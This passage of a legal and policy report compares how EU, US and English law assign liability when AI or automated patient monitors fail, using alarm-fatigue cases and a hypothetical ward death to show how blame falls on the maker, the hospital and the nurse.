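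| Software trained to predict deterioration | Yes | Yes |
| AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency | Yes | Yes, under a separate list |

The wearable is the hardest case because the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under the recitals to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, software intended only for convenience or better performance has no safety function. A maker might describe an alarm filter that way. But the amended definition, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also includes any component whose failure endangers health, and a filter that discards a true alarm would endanger the patient's health.

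### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as emergency triage software, start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market also get a grace period, so a hospital could have two similar monitors on one ward and only the newer one might fall under the rules.

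In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe complained that medical devices had not received the exemption granted to industrial AI. It wanted manufacturers to meet the high-risk requirements through medical device law alone, instead of complying with two sets of rules.

The European Commission can limit certain duties under the AI Act where medical device law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. These include the maker's duty to design for human oversight (Article 14), but not the hospital's duty to provide competent overseers (Article 26). Any limit must leave the overall level of protection unchanged, so this need not harm patients, but it would be worth checking that device law covers details such as how a mute button works.

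The Omnibus also softened a general duty on training. Organisations that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whereas before they had to ensure that staff understood it well enough. For high-risk systems, Article 26 still requires competence. A further proposal the Commission published in December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent.

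### Compensation for defective products in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, determines when a maker has to pay. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive (National Law Review).

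The directive expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it and, if it is meant to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. Both points matter for alarms, because a monitor is meant to prevent harm and any maker can foresee that tired nurses will mute one that keeps giving false alarms.

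Makers also remain responsible after the sale for software they still control. If an update makes an alarm less sensitive, or the maker fails to supply an update needed for safety, the maker can't escape liability by showing that the monitor was sound when the hospital bought it. It can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

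A family would struggle to prove a fault in a secret algorithm, so the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence if the family shows that its claim is plausible. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that it is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

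A maker owes the family the same compensation even if someone else was also at fault, such as a hospital that was short of nurses. It can then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

Under the directive, a hospital isn't liable simply for using a defective monitor, but it can legally become a device's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the device outside the maker's control. This could affect hospitals that retrain predictive software on their own patients' data, unless the maker authorised the change. Epic did so when it advised hospitals to train its revised sepsis model.

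Each EU member state's own law still governs negligence claims against hospitals and clinicians. The European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier where AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What the FDA regulates in the US

In the United States, legal duties depend first on whether software counts as a medical device. Makers of most monitoring devices need FDA clearance before selling them, and hospitals have to report deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to, including through user error. Since 2016, federal law has excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, provided it meets all four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions.

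| To stay outside device regulation, software must | Difficulty for monitoring software |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Repeated readings from a sensor form a pattern, but an occasional set of routine vital signs generally doesn't |
| Work with medical information about the patient | A single blood pressure or laboratory result qualifies, but a stream of readings doesn't |
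| Support a clinician's judgement without directing it | An alarm for sepsis counts as a specific diagnostic output |
| Let the clinician review the basis for its advice independently | In an emergency there is no time to do this |

At a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials gave the example of software that analyses hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate and alerts staff to deterioration. This software is a device because it fails all four conditions. Software that analyses signals from wearables to detect a heart attack is also a device, as is software that analyses a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions to decide when to do a caesarean.

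Scores based on spot checks are harder to classify. Software that adds up a NEWS2 total from one routine set of vital signs probably passes the test on patterns, but could fail the test on independent review if it prompts staff to call an emergency team. The FDA says it won't enforce the rules against software that gives a single risk score, provided one score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It would still regulate a program that predicts a heart attack or stroke within 24 hours, though officials added that not every 24-hour prediction is too urgent for independent review. By this reasoning, Epic's deterioration index looks like a device. CONCERN's status is less clear because it counts nurses' entries instead of analysing readings, yet is meant to get help to patients quickly.

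The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to guard against automation bias. The FDA says the bias gets worse under time pressure, and treats this as a reason to regulate software used for urgent decisions as a device. The American approach seems more realistic about what a nurse can do on a night shift. However, the FDA's guidance isn't binding, and it covers only whether software is a device, not how many patients a nurse should have.

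### Following or overriding a machine in the US

American malpractice law varies by state, but a patient generally has to prove that a clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague and that this caused the harm. Expert witnesses usually describe the standard. Whether the clinician followed or overrode a machine doesn't by itself determine negligence.

Jurors may judge a doctor who accepts an AI's advice differently from one who rejects it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged doctors whose patients had come to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting unusual advice in favour of standard care gave doctors no similar protection. These results suggest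 that a doctor who overrides a machine's conventional advice takes a legal risk. However, participants read short scenarios about drug doses, with no lawyers or expert witnesses, so the results are only a rough guide to a real trial about a monitor.

Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence and for their own. The best-known American case on a hospital's own duties, *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), involved manual observation. A college football player's toes became swollen, dark and cold in a plaster cast, and he eventually lost the leg. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, partly because the jury could have found that the nurses didn't check the circulation often enough or report the danger to the hospital's management.

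A monitor's maker can also be sued. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that full FDA approval blocks many state-law claims, but most monitors go through a quicker clearance process that generally doesn't block them.

The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a federal bill proposed by US Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal, would require policies on using and overriding decision software and protect clinicians from retaliation for rejecting its advice. According to MeriTalk, Markey said he had heard from nurses who could not override such software without permission. National Nurses United, a union, backed the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

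The bill is not law. In June 2026, Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still listed it as in committee, with no action since its introduction in October 2025. Some states have general whistleblower laws that cover hospital staff. California's, for example, protects staff who complain about unsafe care. But a nurse who ignores a low score and calls the emergency team has made a clinical decision, not a complaint, so it is less clear that such a law would protect the nurse.

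A right to override also needs limits. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, overrode an automated medicine cabinet, took out a muscle-paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and gave it to a patient, who died. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022. Her lawyers said nurses at the hospital routinely overrode the cabinets at the time. A law that protects nurses who override a machine on clinical judgment shouldn't excuse them from reading the label, but the case helps explain why nurses want the difference between judgment and carelessness set out in writing.

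### The UK

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Great Britain regulates monitors mainly under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the rules. An approved body must assess most vital-sign monitors before sale. Since June 2025, makers have also had stricter duties to collect and report information about safety problems after sale.

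In England, two NHS standards serve some of the same purposes as Articles 14 and 26. DCB0129 applies to makers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and a log of possible hazards and the steps taken to reduce them. Muted alarms should be listed as a hazard in both logs. Naming an officer responsible for the system is a better model than naming only the nurse on duty.

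Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a maker is liable for a defective product even if nobody proves it was careless. Software built into a wearable is part of the product, but it is unclear whether the Act covers software supplied on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025.

The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) regulates nurses, midwives and nursing associates. The 2018 version of its *Code* requires them to identify signs of worsening health accurately, refer patients in time, keep proper records and speak up about risks to safety. These duties apply whether or not a machine took the readings. A nurse who thinks staffing is dangerous therefore has to say so, and should keep a record of having done so. If the NMC investigates, it can consider working conditions, but it judges the individual nurse and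 can't order the hospital to hire more staff.

The family would normally sue the NHS trust rather than the nurse, because an employer is liable for its staff's negligence at work. NHS Resolution, a public body, handles the claims and pays them from a fund to which English trusts contribute. A trust can also be directly at fault. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (1989), the Court of Appeal found a hospital negligent because its arrangements for calling an obstetrician had left a woman waiting more than an hour for the delivery of her second twin.

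English courts ask whether a clinician acted as a responsible body of colleagues would have, and whether that practice is logically defensible. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the monitor showed misleadingly low oxygen and staff gave the baby too much. The Court of Appeal held in 1986 that inexperience did not lower the standard required of the junior doctor's post, but that he had met it by asking a senior colleague to check his work. It found the senior colleague negligent for missing the mistake. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the excess oxygen had caused the baby's blindness.

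This rule is harsh on staff who never learned a manual skill. If a ward expects nurses to recognise a false reading, a nurse can't defend herself by saying that nobody taught her how. The trust that put her there would have to pay, so it has a financial reason to train her.

NHS trusts in England have to tell patients or their families about serious safety incidents, apologise and report what they find, whether or not anyone sues.

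### Alarms that staff silenced or missed

Lawsuits over alarms often end in secret settlements, as the Springhill case did, but a few are on the public record. In January 2010, an 89-year-old man died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston after someone had turned off the crisis alarm on his heart monitor. His heart rate fell for about 20 minutes before his heart stopped. Lower-level warnings sounded at the nurses' station and scrolled across signs in the corridor, but none of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing or seeing them.

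Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Liz Kowalczyk reported in The Boston Globe in 2011 that the hospital had agreed to pay the family $850,000. The investigators' conclusion is stronger evidence than the settlement, and they blamed a condition of the ward more than any one nurse.

In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, reported 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. In 36 of the incidents, staff had wrongly turned off an alarm. Hospitals report such incidents voluntarily, so the true number is probably much higher.

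Under English law, a clinician can be held criminally liable for a patient's death. In *R v Adomako* (1994), the House of Lords upheld an anaesthetist's conviction for manslaughter. During an eye operation in 1987, the tube carrying oxygen to his patient became disconnected. About four and a half minutes later, an alarm sounded on the automatic blood pressure monitor. He checked the equipment and gave a drug to raise the pulse, but didn't check the tube, and the patient's heart stopped.

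Prosecutors said the anaesthetist had failed to notice that the ventilator's own alarm was off, that the patient's chest wasn't moving and that the patient was turning blue. One expert said a competent anaesthetist would have recognised the problem within 15 seconds. The alarm that did sound responded to a late effect of the fault, so he would have had several more minutes to act if he had relied on watching the patient. However, he was in direct charge of one patient, so the case is a poor guide to how a court would treat a ward nurse responsible for nine patients.

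Even a proven failure to respond may not lead to compensation. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a nurse twice called a doctor to a two-year-old with breathing difficulties. No doctor came, and one junior doctor's pager had a flat battery. The boy suffered brain damage and later died. The hospital accepted that a doctor should have attended. But the claim failed because the doctor said she would not have inserted a breathing tube even if she had come, and the court found that this would have been defensible.

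### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can protect the reputation of the technology and its makers by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators put much of the blame on the operators, though a control-room light had misled them into thinking an open valve was closed.

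A nurse who oversees monitors is exposed in this way. She didn't choose the device, its false alarm rate or the number of patients, but the log names her as the person who muted the alarm. A law that requires human oversight could make this worse if a hospital treats naming someone on a form as enough. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter warned that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Experiments in which clinicians followed a computer's wrong advice support his warning.

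Someone has to go to the patient, and if an alert goes to every nurse, it may go unanswered. In Boston, ten nurses were within range of the warnings. If the hospital had assigned that patient's alerts to one of them, with a second nurse as backup, she would have known that she was responsible for answering. Families also want a person who can explain what happened. In AFT's *Healthcare workers warn*, Vicky Byrd of the Montana Nurses Association objected to a proposal to let AI make decisions about care, arguing that patients have a right to workers who can be held accountable.

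Each argument is right about a different kind of accountability. A ward needs a named nurse for each alert, because otherwise staff wait for each other to respond. But that doesn't mean the nurse should be blamed when she can't answer it. Whoever could have prevented the failure should have to explain it and pay compensation. When the cause is a high false alarm rate or an unfilled shift, that is usually the manufacturer or the hospital.

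This principle would protect a nurse who muted an alarm to deal with a cardiac arrest in the next room, provided she asked someone else to watch the screen or had nobody to ask. It wouldn't protect a nurse who muted an alarm on a quiet night and went to sleep, because she had the time and means to respond.

### One night under three systems

Suppose late in 2028 a man recovering from surgery is on a pump that gives him an opioid. He wears a new model of monitor whose software uses machine learning to filter out false alarms. The senior doctor has agreed that the monitor can replace the patient's 2 a.m. observations. The ward planned to have three nurses for 18 patients, but one nurse is off sick, so the other two have nine patients each instead of six.

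- By 00.50, the monitor has given nine false alarms in four hours. The nurse mutes it, and the mute has no time limit.
- At 02.15, his breathing slows to 7 a minute. The screen at the nurses' station turns red without a sound.
- At 03.20, the nurse finds him in cardiac arrest. He dies.

On these facts, the sensor and the software worked. The family would argue that the maker's design was defective because it produced so many false alarms and let a nurse silence the alarm indefinitely. They would also argue that the hospital was at fault for understaffing the ward and having no rule on muting alarms.

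The family generally has to prove its case, so the table lists what each of the other parties would want to show in reply. The table uses German law to represent the EU because negligence law differs between member states.

| Party | Germany | United States | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | The monitor was as safe as people could expect, even if tired staff muted it | The design was reasonable and the warnings were adequate under state law | The monitor was as safe as people could expect, and the maker had told the trust about the risk |
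| Hospital | It trained and supported its overseers, and the risk was not fully within its control | Its staffing and alarm rules met the accepted standard | It had tried to fill the shift and had a safe plan for running short |
| Senior doctor | Replacing the 2 a.m. check with the monitor met the professional standard | An expert would support the decision | Responsible colleagues would have done the same, for logical reasons |
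| Nurse | She acted with proper care, given her other patients | A reasonably careful nurse would have done the same | The same, and she had reported the staff shortage as the *Code* requires |

The family would probably find it easiest to recover money from the maker under the EU's directive. Muting was foreseeable, the product was meant to prevent this kind of harm, and the family could ask the court to order disclosure of the false alarm records. If the loss is €1 million and both the defect and the short staffing caused it, the maker could owe the family the whole sum. The maker could then seek a share from the hospital. If a court held the hospital 40% responsible, the maker would end up paying €600,000.

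German law may help the family against the hospital too. Courts there presume an error when the harm was caused by a risk that the hospital could fully control. Such risks can include faulty equipment, but it is less clear that they would include a nurse switching off a working alarm. If the error was gross, the hospital would also have to prove that the error did not cause the death.

In the United States, much would depend on which state the ward was in. California requires at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards, so even the planned staffing would have been illegal there. Most states set no minimum, so the family would need an expert to say that nine patients was too many. The hospital's alarm policy could also be evidence. Since 2016 the Joint Commission has expected hospitals to specify who may turn alarms off, and a hospital without such a rule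 would have trouble explaining why one nurse made the decision alone.

In England, the trust would have to explain the death to the family, and a coroner would probably hold an inquest. The family would sue the trust for the nurse's and doctor's mistakes and for the staffing. The trust could not excuse itself by blaming the nurse. She might face an NMC investigation even if the trust had already paid compensation.

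The result could also depend on how likely a prompt response was to have saved him. Suppose the loss is again worth 1 million in the local currency. If experts put the chance of survival at 60%, an English court would award the full sum, because survival was more likely than not. At 40%, it would normally award nothing, but the family could recover about 400,000 in Massachusetts, whose highest court has accepted claims for the loss of a chance of survival.

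That makes the hour between 02.15 and 03.20 the most important part of the evidence. Experts would want the raw breathing readings to judge when naloxone could still have worked, and the alarm log to check whether the nine earlier alarms were false. If some of them were the first signs that he was breathing too slowly, which is possible, the nurse would have more to explain. The log can't show where she was at 02.15, so that same night the hospital should record who was on duty, how many patients each nurse had and what else was happening on the ward, before memories fade.
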